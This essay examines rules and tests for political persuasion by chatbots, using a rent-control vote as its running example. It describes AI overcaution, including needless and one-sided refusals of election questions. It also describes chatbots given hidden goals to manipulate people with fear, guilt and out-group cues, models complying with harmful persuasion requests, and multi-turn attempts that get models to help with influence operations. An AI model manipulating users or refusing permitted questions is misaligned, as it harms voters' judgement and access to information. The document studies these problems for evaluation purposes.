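A rule about supporting people's agency can also become an excuse for overruling them. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. A chatbot could therefore tell the voter that her building is exempt from the measure, but it shouldn't withhold the case she asked for because it predicts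 that she would prefer a balanced one on reflection.

### Campaigns, targeting and hidden instructions

The companies' rules on campaigning have less in common. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec prohibited the model from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, and neither users nor developers could override this. The model could write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it wasn't aimed at anyone in particular, but it had to refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use the economic anxieties of young British adults to stir up anti-government feeling. OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so these examples are probably still a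 fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

One example shows how strict the rule was. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters and an interest in AI policy is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and asks the model to change his view. Although he has plainly consented, the model should give him only general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests. Otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. An outright refusal would also violate the Spec.

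A chatbot usually can't check who is typing, so this is a good reason to deny a waiver that the listener himself would be entitled to give. The man loses little, since he still gets the arguments, and personalisation added little to persuasion in experiments. But the approved answer suggests points that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters", which looks a lot like tailoring.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky mechanism, but OpenAI used targeting to decide what its model must refuse. The low ranking makes sense because relevance doesn't make an argument manipulative. A rule about targeting, however, is much easier to apply, because a reviewer can see that a request names a person or a group, whereas deciding whether the finished message would exploit them takes judgement. But the rule also covers innocent requests. The model might have to refuse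 a tenants' group that wanted a leaflet to persuade pensioners to vote "yes", even if the leaflet did no more than discuss fixed incomes.

Anthropic's usage policy once banned all campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025 the company narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, so a candidate can draft a speech with Claude. In a statement on political even-handedness that November, Anthropic also described training Claude not to produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as propaganda. Since a candidate's speech is meant to alter political views, how this limit applies depends almost entirely on what counts as "unduly".

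Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation partly as a severe risk from powerful models. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework, which governs dangerous capabilities, has included a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. One frightening reply about rent control would fall far below that threshold. The company's researchers also study much smaller effects, and Google published some of their results in documents about its Gemini 3 Pro model.

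None of this fully settles what a chatbot should do when a business has set it up to take a side. OpenAI's rule against steering concerned an agenda of the model's own, so its wording doesn't cover an agenda supplied by the landlords' association. The October 2025 Spec forbade the model to quietly apply a developer's instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the developer had explicitly marked those instructions as confidential. The ban on lobbying would presumably apply to the association anyway. But the exception matters for other sponsors, who may want to keep confidential the instructions that listeners most need to know about.

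Under Anthropic's constitution, a business that builds a product on Claude can turn off Claude's default of presenting balanced perspectives, but it can't have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or threats. This rules out giving voters an invented deadline. It less clearly rules out giving them a sound argument without disclosing its sponsor.

### What European law forbids

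Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative systems. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
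4. This causes them to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system may count as "purposefully" manipulative if it picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, even though the word suggests that someone must have wanted to manipulate people. This avoids the main difficulty with the philosophers' definitions that require an intention. The guidelines also leave ordinary lawful persuasion outside the ban. They discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and an authority should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

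If the scene with the packing boxes frightens the voter into voting "no", the first four conditions could all hold, but the fifth probably wouldn't. She has lost no money, and a few minutes of worry is hardly a significant psychological harm. She has lost a fair chance to weigh the risk, but that is a process harm, and Article 5 doesn't ban a system for that alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes. The paper uses a lower threshold in its own tests, partly because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

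If the measure fails and rents rise, thousands of tenants may suffer. But to count this as significant harm in a case against the chatbot, a regulator would have to decide that the voters had chosen badly, and the persuasion principle is meant to keep that kind of reasoning out of government. A chatbot that tricks people into missing the registration deadline would be an easier case, because losing their vote harms them however they would have voted.

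So the threshold excludes many wrongs, and in politics it also leads officials to answer a question they shouldn't. Removing it would be worse, because a government could then punish any political message it judged manipulative. Developers' own rules are a safer way to address the wrongs that the threshold excludes.

### Paid messages and federal contracts

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, depends less on judging the message. It covers messages from or on behalf of political actors, and others designed to influence a vote, including a local one. A political advert must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and the vote it concerns, and shows whether it was targeted. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if those people explicitly consent to that use, and can't use sensitive data,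 such as religion or political opinions, to profile them.

If a European city held the rent-control vote, the association's chatbot would probably have to name the association, and it would need the voter's consent before using information about her mother to target her. The frightening reply would still be legal as long as it was labeled. The regulation wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that was accidentally biased against the measure, since nobody had paid for or designed the bias.

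Listener autonomy supports this sort of law fairly easily, because no official has to rule on which arguments are fair. But Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than comply with the new regulation, so campaigns lost two of the main ways to reach people who might have wanted to hear from them.

American constitutional law would probably block many rules about what chatbots may say on politics, but the government has more freedom to choose what it buys. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* recounts that a July 2025 executive order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts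 those judgements or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for taking the system out of service. Guidance from the White House budget office that December told agencies what to request from suppliers, including documentation about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

The exception for judgements the user requests or can see is sensible, and it would protect the one-sided case the voter asked for. The order's own wording is less neutral, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no example from the other side. The order applies only to what agencies buy, but a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Ordinary voters would then read answers that partly reflect what the current administration finds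 acceptable, with no law they could challenge.

### When the rules make a chatbot refuse

A developer worried about breaking these rules can always have its chatbot refuse to answer. A manipulative reply may embarrass the company if someone posts a screenshot, while a refusal to answer a voter's question is less likely to be noticed. In 2024 Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections as a precaution, and people found that it wouldn't answer even some simple factual questions.

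Refusals harm listeners more than this suggests. A voter who can't get an answer about rent control may turn to whoever will talk to her, which could be the association's bot. Refusals also affect some groups more than others. Before the 2026 midterms, for example, chatbots failed to answer voting questions far more often in Spanish than in English. The harm is greatest for people with little time and few other sources.

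Written rules can treat a needless refusal as a failure, as OpenAI's 2025 examples did. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. But training against needless refusals may conflict with training against manipulation. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' written rules, found that GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on the rules overall, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals.

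People also disagree about where the line should be. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the public's rankings of model replies with rankings based on the Spec. The two sets of rankings matched about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Whatever rule a developer adopts, some users will think the model refuses too much and others too little.

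It is usually best for the model to refuse the manipulative method but still help with the message. In OpenAI's example about the neighbour, the model won't exploit his insecurities but offers to draft a persuasive letter that isn't personal. If a campaign volunteer wants a text that will terrify tenants, a chatbot can offer one that gives the eviction figures and describes honestly what an eviction is like.

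### Rules for the six replies

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The six replies about rent control have the same weakness, so each rule needs a harder case beside it.

Some cases are hard because nobody has the facts. If no city has tried a cap as low as 3%, the chatbot can't tell the voter how likely an eviction is. But losing her home would be so serious that leaving out the possibility could also mislead her. The chatbot should tell her that she might be evicted and that nobody knows the odds, without describing the packing boxes.

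Consent causes other difficulties. Suppose the voter asks for whatever accurate argument is most likely to change her mind, given everything the system knows about her. Listener autonomy allows this, since she knows what she is getting, but a rule designed to stop impostors doesn't. An impostor is less likely if the system has months of her conversations than if it has one self-description that anybody could have typed, so a developer could reasonably be more permissive in the first case.

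The rules in the table are for developers. Only the one about sponsors would also make a good law.

| Reply | Verdict of the listener-based argument | Rule | Can the user waive it? | Hardest borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | Acceptable, and the right default | Give the strongest relevant points on each side, and separate settled facts from disputed forecasts and values | Yes, by asking for one side | The evidence is lopsided, so equal space would create false balance |
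| True facts from one side only | Wrongs her if she expects an assessment | Include the strongest opposing evidence unless she knows she is getting one side | Yes, if she understands what she is giving up | She wants an answer in one sentence, and only one point fits |
| Appeal to fear | Wrongs her if the fear goes beyond the evidence | Describe a danger together with its likelihood, or say that the likelihood is unknown | She can ask for vivid detail, but not waive accuracy about the risk | The harm would be ruinous and nobody knows the odds |
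| Argument fitted to her profile | Acceptable if the profile selects topics, wrong if it selects which side's evidence she sees | Use what she has revealed to find relevant evidence, and give both sides of it | Partly: she can ask for a tailored case, but the system may be unable to confirm who is asking | She wants the argument most likely to change her own mind |
| Argument from an undisclosed sponsor | Wrongs her even if the argument is good | Name the sponsor and the aim before the conversation starts | No, because she can't consent to a sponsor she doesn't know about | The association pays for the service but gives no instructions about the measure |
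| Strongest one-sided case, on request | Acceptable, and refusing would fail her | Give the best honest case, and offer the other side in a sentence | Her request already waives balance, but accuracy remains | She says she knows the other side, but her question shows that she has misread the measure |

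## Testing whether a system keeps to the limits

A developer that has told its chatbot not to exaggerate the danger of eviction still has to check whether the chatbot complies. A test of conduct examines what the chatbot writes, for example by counting manipulative cues in its replies. A test of influence measures the chatbot's effect on the people who talk to it, for example by comparing their opinions before and after. A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on the other, because it might invent a deadline that a voter ignores, or change thousands of votes without using any manipulative cues.

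### Counting manipulative cues

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026) applied both kinds of test to the same conversations. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy (3,603 participants), finance and health.

These participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

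- Told to manipulate. The chatbot had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Hidden goal only. The chatbot had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Information cards. The participant read six short arguments for one side and didn't talk to a chatbot.

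After a conversation of at least five exchanges, participants rated the proposal again. They could also agree to sign a petition and to donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had made up both the petition and the group.

An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade text, checked every reply for the eight cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% from the chatbot that only had a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

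| Result in the public policy experiments | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | No replies |
| Neutral or sympathetic participants who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Opposed participants who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

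Both chatbots clearly beat the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be chance. The cards were one-sided too, so the table shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. But the chatbot with more than three times the other's rate of cues was not detectably more persuasive.

The cues may still have made a difference. The gap between 49% and 46% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the instruction to manipulate could have added anywhere from nothing to almost ten points. The instruction did help in some other experiments. In one, the chatbots recommended one of two invented food supplements. Among participants who had preferred the other supplement, 55% switched when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only a hidden goal.

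The results also varied by country. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. A developer that tests its chatbot only on Americans therefore can't assume that Indian voters would react similarly.

### What a limit on cues achieves

These results are a problem for a developer whose only rule against manipulation is a list of forbidden cues. The chatbot with only a hidden goal used far fewer cues but lost little or no persuasive power on public policy. A landlords' association could have its chatbot follow the rule and still win most of the votes it would have won by breaking it.

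The rule is still worth having, because an invented deadline wrongs a voter even if she sees through it. But we can't tell from a low count of cues how many votes a chatbot changes. Nor can we conclude that it treated people fairly, since both chatbots in the experiment hid their aim from everyone they talked to, including people who received no cues.

A rate per reply can also understate how often listeners encounter cues. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue and cues fall at random, a five-reply conversation has a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵) of containing at least one. At 30.3% per reply, the chance is 84%. The real shares are probably lower because cues will cluster in some conversations, but a developer should report the rate per conversation as well as the rate per reply.

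The rate depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions and on who is listening. When the researchers had Gemini talk to participants simulated by another language model, the rates rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a hidden goal. When they told Gemini only to help the simulated participant reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. This condition is the closest to a voter asking a general-purpose chatbot about rent control, so it would be a mistake to quote the 8.8% as the rate at which Gemini manipulates ordinary users.

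Checking which cues persuade people won't reliably identify the most harmful ones. In the experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations don't show that scaring people backfires, since a chatbot may appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting. Even if it does backfire, a voter frightened by a chatbot has grounds for complaint, and a developer that removed only the cues that persuade would leave the appeals to fear in place.

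Asking users wouldn't solve the problem either. Participants in the policy experiments rated how far the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The chatbot with only a hidden goal averaged 3.7 out of 5 and the one told to manipulate averaged 3.5, although both had argued for one side throughout.

### Whether an AI judge can recognise manipulation

Nobody can read millions of replies, so developers rely on AI judges. DeepMind's researchers checked theirs against human judgments. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When it reported a cue in this harder set, the raters agreed about 70% of the time.

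Some cases are hard to judge partly because the text alone doesn't settle them. Under DeepMind's definition, a message is an appeal to fear only if the speaker exaggerates or invents a danger. A model judge or human rater who doesn't know the local eviction figures therefore has to guess whether a warning about eviction exaggerates the danger.

People also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The researchers had experts label a small number of the hard cases and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with ordinary raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, if conservative, idea of manipulation. That reading seems generous, since 0.15 is barely above chance. Perhaps nobody in the exercise had a settled idea of manipulation.

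Such a judge is good enough for rough comparisons but not for enforcing a precise threshold. Random errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, although the judge could still be stricter with one style of writing than another. But if 30% of the flags behind the 8.8% were wrong, the true rate would be about 6%, plus any cues the judge missed. A chatbot could pass or fail a 7% limit depending on which judge a company chose, so people should check the borderline flags against the relevant facts about rents.

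### Whether both sides get the same treatment

Testers can check whether a chatbot favours one side by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour and having a judge compare the replies. This can expose a chatbot that writes a strong case against rent control and a weak one in favour, which a count of cues would miss. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released a test of this kind in November 2025. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 95% for political neutrality in the company's own evaluations, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as earlier Claude models on prompts about bias.

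Another test produced much lower scores for leading models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, had models argue for and against each, and scored framing separately from helpfulness. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent framing and between 64% and 88% for helpfulness. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but refused to write one on Islam and instead offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

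Separate scores are useful because a model can do well on one measure while failing the other. A model that hedges about everything will look consistent in its framing without helping anyone, and one that goes along with whatever each user wants will look helpful even though its language may be harsher about one side. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on both goals together, with about 500 prompts for each. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any of the leading models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies during training and GPT-5.5 graded the final test, so the model couldn't have done well merely by learning what one grader scores highly.

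A system's score for even-handedness depends heavily on the judge. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages. Three judges from different companies graded the same pairs of texts, and the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Differences of a few points between two chatbots therefore mean little unless the same judge graded both. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one disagreement between judges arose because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A voter who asked for a case for rent control and got only a polite acknowledgement would disagree with that grade.

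The judges did agree on where the problems were. Amayuelas and colleagues found the least even-handed treatment on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models, so switching to another company's chatbot wouldn't have helped a user much. The wording of a request also affected where a model's "neutral" text fell between its own arguments for and against. Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how even-handed a chatbot is, whether it's a slanted one posted on social media or a fair one in a company's press release.

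Refusals also need to be compared in pairs, because a model's overall refusal rate doesn't show how often it refuses only one side of a pair. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested models on international conflicts, found that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B each fully refused more than a fifth of requests. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B.

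OpenAI has tried to estimate how often slanted answers occur in practice. Its test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), checks for faults such as favouring one side of an ambiguous question or refusing political questions without good reason. The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's own measure, fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed political bias. That figure covers ChatGPT replies in general, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the share of biased replies to questions about a ballot measure could be far higher. OpenAI also acknowledged that it designed the test mainly for English and for the United States.

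All of these tests work best when the two sides are comparable. A judge that looks only for symmetry would mark a chatbot down for avoiding false balance, such as by correcting one campaign's claim that the rent-control measure cancels existing leases.

### Whether a system is willing to persuade

For some subjects, researchers can't ethically test whether an AI system succeeds in persuading real people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) therefore measures whether models try to persuade. In its test, one model is told to persuade, another plays the user, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The subjects range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism.

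*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), found sharp differences between companies' newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with requests to persuade the user of something clearly harmful. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of them, but that fell to about 25% when the researchers let it reason for longer. All three companies have released models since then, but the results show that a developer can train a model to refuse these requests, and that a new version may stop refusing them.

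A high score for willingness to persuade can be acceptable in ordinary politics, since a voter may ask the chatbot for the best case against rent control. The test doesn't distinguish a careful argument from a scare story. It also instructs the model to persuade, so it can't show whether the model would do so unprompted. A version for listener autonomy would leave out that instruction. Simulated voters would ask what a rent control measure does or how to register, and the judge would count how often the chatbot started pushing them towards one side.

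Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers a different risk, that of somebody using a chatbot to deceive other people. On single requests about elections, some legitimate and some harmful, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, where the user worked step by step towards an influence operation with fake personas or fabricated content, Opus's rate fell to 94% and Sonnet's to 90%. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also monitors models once they are in use, which should make repeated attempts riskier for the user.

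### Comparing a chatbot with a citizens' discussion

A test of influence needs some idea of which changes in opinion are good, as well as a measure of how far opinions move. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested language models' ability to change other models' opinions, and reported that a training method reduced the shifts by up to 62%. Smaller shifts aren't necessarily an improvement, since a chatbot that refused to discuss rent control would shift nobody's opinion on it. Simulated listeners are also cheaper to test than people, but they may not react as people do.

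*DeliberationBench*, from March 2026, takes its standard from deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue and question experts with opposing views. The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with between 393 and 962 participants each. They recruited 4,088 Americans online to discuss 65 proposals from those polls with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The proposals included a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and cash grants of $1,000 a month for all adults. They covered 12 topics, half of which concerned how chatbots should behave.

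Nobody told the models to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average, while the rest talked to it about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll.

Proposals that gained support when citizens deliberated also tended to gain support when people talked to a chatbot. This held for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not for the travel group. So the models seem to have moved people in roughly the direction that study and discussion would have.

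The researchers found no significant overall differences in how the six models moved opinion, even though participants liked some much better than others. People rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but its influence was similar. The experiment could easily have missed small differences, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

Opinions moved closer together after deliberation in the polls, but not after conversations with the chatbots. The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the questions about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

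It isn't certain that discussing the topics caused the wider spread. The rise from before to after was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group wasn't (p = 0.07). If discussing the topics had no effect on the spread, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. The researchers suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot that agrees with everybody would push people on opposite sides further apart, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll have to face someone who disagrees with them.

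### Why the right direction isn't enough

Suppose a deliberative poll found that support for the rent-control measure fell by six points after discussion, and three chatbots each reduce it by the same amount. The first explains the evidence on both sides, the second describes a family packing its boxes, and the third flatters each voter's intelligence and then recommends a "no" vote. All three match the poll's result, but only the first respects the voter's judgement.

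A correlation across many proposals is even weaker evidence. Suppose deliberation shifts support for three housing measures by −6, −2 and +1 points, and a chatbot shifts it by −18, −6 and +3. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot's effect is three times as large. Averages also hide what happens to individuals. A chatbot could talk some people out of well-founded views and others out of mistakes, and the average might still look like the result of a good discussion.

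*DeliberationBench* states that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms. It also accepts that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the experts left out of the briefing. Polls also go out of date, and the paper excludes immigration because the relevant information had changed too much since the last poll.

They therefore warn against training models to match the benchmark, and listener autonomy gives another reason not to. A developer that rewarded its chatbot for reducing support by six points would have chosen in advance what voters should end up thinking, which is what Strauss objected to in censorship. The objection would hold even though the target came from a fair discussion among other citizens. The chatbot would also learn to use whatever methods reached the target, including appeals to fear.

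Tests of conduct have a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tried to make a model more even-handed by training it on 3,240 new pairs of prompts, built from the categories and task types in Anthropic's test, and then evaluated it with Anthropic's method. The new prompts kept the model from simply memorising the answers, but a better score could still mean that it had only learned how to handle that type of prompt. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* had a better check, because it also tested its trained model on Anthropic's prompts, which were worded very differently from its own.

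### Testing listener autonomy itself

None of these tests measures whether a voter ends up better able to judge for herself. *DeliberationBench* comes closest in its reasoning, because it defends deliberative polls partly on the grounds that participants learn things and change their minds "primarily by recognizing reasons they endorse". But its experiment measured people's opinions and their ratings of the conversation, and did not check what they had learned or whether they still endorsed the change later.

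A more direct test could measure all of this. Before a vote on rent control, researchers would randomly assign undecided voters to talk to the chatbot being tested, talk to a version instructed to win "no" votes, or read a short guide approved by both campaigns. They would include the manipulative version to check the test itself, which would not be useful if it couldn't distinguish that version from the guide. Researchers would then look at three things.

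| What to measure | How to measure it | A fault it could catch | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Questions about the measure and its likely effects, and how sure she is of each answer | The eviction scene that leaves out how rare evictions are | She may know the facts and still have faced unfair pressure |
| Knowledge of the other side | She writes the best case for the view she rejects, and people who hold that view rate it | True facts from one side only | She may have known the other side already |
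| Later endorsement | Weeks later, she learns how the chatbot was set up and what it left out, and says whether she still accepts its influence | A hidden sponsor | Flattery may have made her fond of the chatbot |

Understanding is the easiest to score. Suppose landlords sold 0.5% of flats after similar caps. A voter who answers 30% when asked what share they sold is off by 29.5 percentage points. If people who talked to the chatbot are further off on average than people who read the guide, and more confident, the chatbot has probably left them with a fear that the evidence doesn't support. The questions should come from both campaigns, because a test with questions only about neglected repairs would favour a chatbot that discussed only neglected repairs.

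To measure knowledge of the other side, researchers could ask a voter who now opposes the measure to explain why a sensible person might support it. Supporters would then rate her answer without knowing which group she was in. She only has to give a version of the case that they would recognise, even if she finds it unconvincing. She can hardly do that if the chatbot was her only source and never mentioned the study about older tenants. Testing her before the conversation as well would show how much she already knew, which matters most for a voter who asks for a one-sided case because she is familiar with the other side.

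Later endorsement is the hardest to measure and probably the most important. A few weeks after the conversation, researchers would show the voter a transcript, the chatbot's instructions, and the strongest evidence it left out, and tell her who paid for it. They would then ask again for her opinion of the measure, and whether she was content with how the chatbot had influenced her. There is some evidence that this kind of information makes a difference. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, notices that exposed a chatbot's tactics during the conversation removed most of its influence.

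A voter who changes her mind at this stage may have learned something new rather than been wronged, so her reasons matter more than the change itself. She is complaining about the chatbot if she says "It should have told me about that study," but not if she says "I hadn't thought about repairs since then." Readers of the guide should go through the same review, because some people will regret any decision if researchers ask them about it for long enough.

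People can also endorse influence that was bad for them. A voter may defend the conversation that led her to vote "no", and the more the chatbot won her trust, the more warmly she may defend it. So researchers shouldn't let a high endorsement score make up for a low understanding score. Developers shouldn't train on endorsement either, since a chatbot rewarded for it would probably learn to please people. A chatbot that invents a deadline has broken the rules even if every voter who saw that deadline scored well on all three measures.

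The test would need many participants. Suppose 80% of those who read the guide later endorse its influence, and researchers want to know whether the figure for the chatbot is as low as 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they need about 1,100 people in each group to complete the follow-up. Smaller studies can be falsely reassuring. Kowal and colleagues point out that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than earlier models did. The average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the study was too small to establish whether the increase was real.

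Developers release new models too often to run such a study on each one. They could run the cheaper tests of conduct on every release, and the full study before major elections or when those tests show a change. They should also repeat the study in each country and language where many voters use the system.
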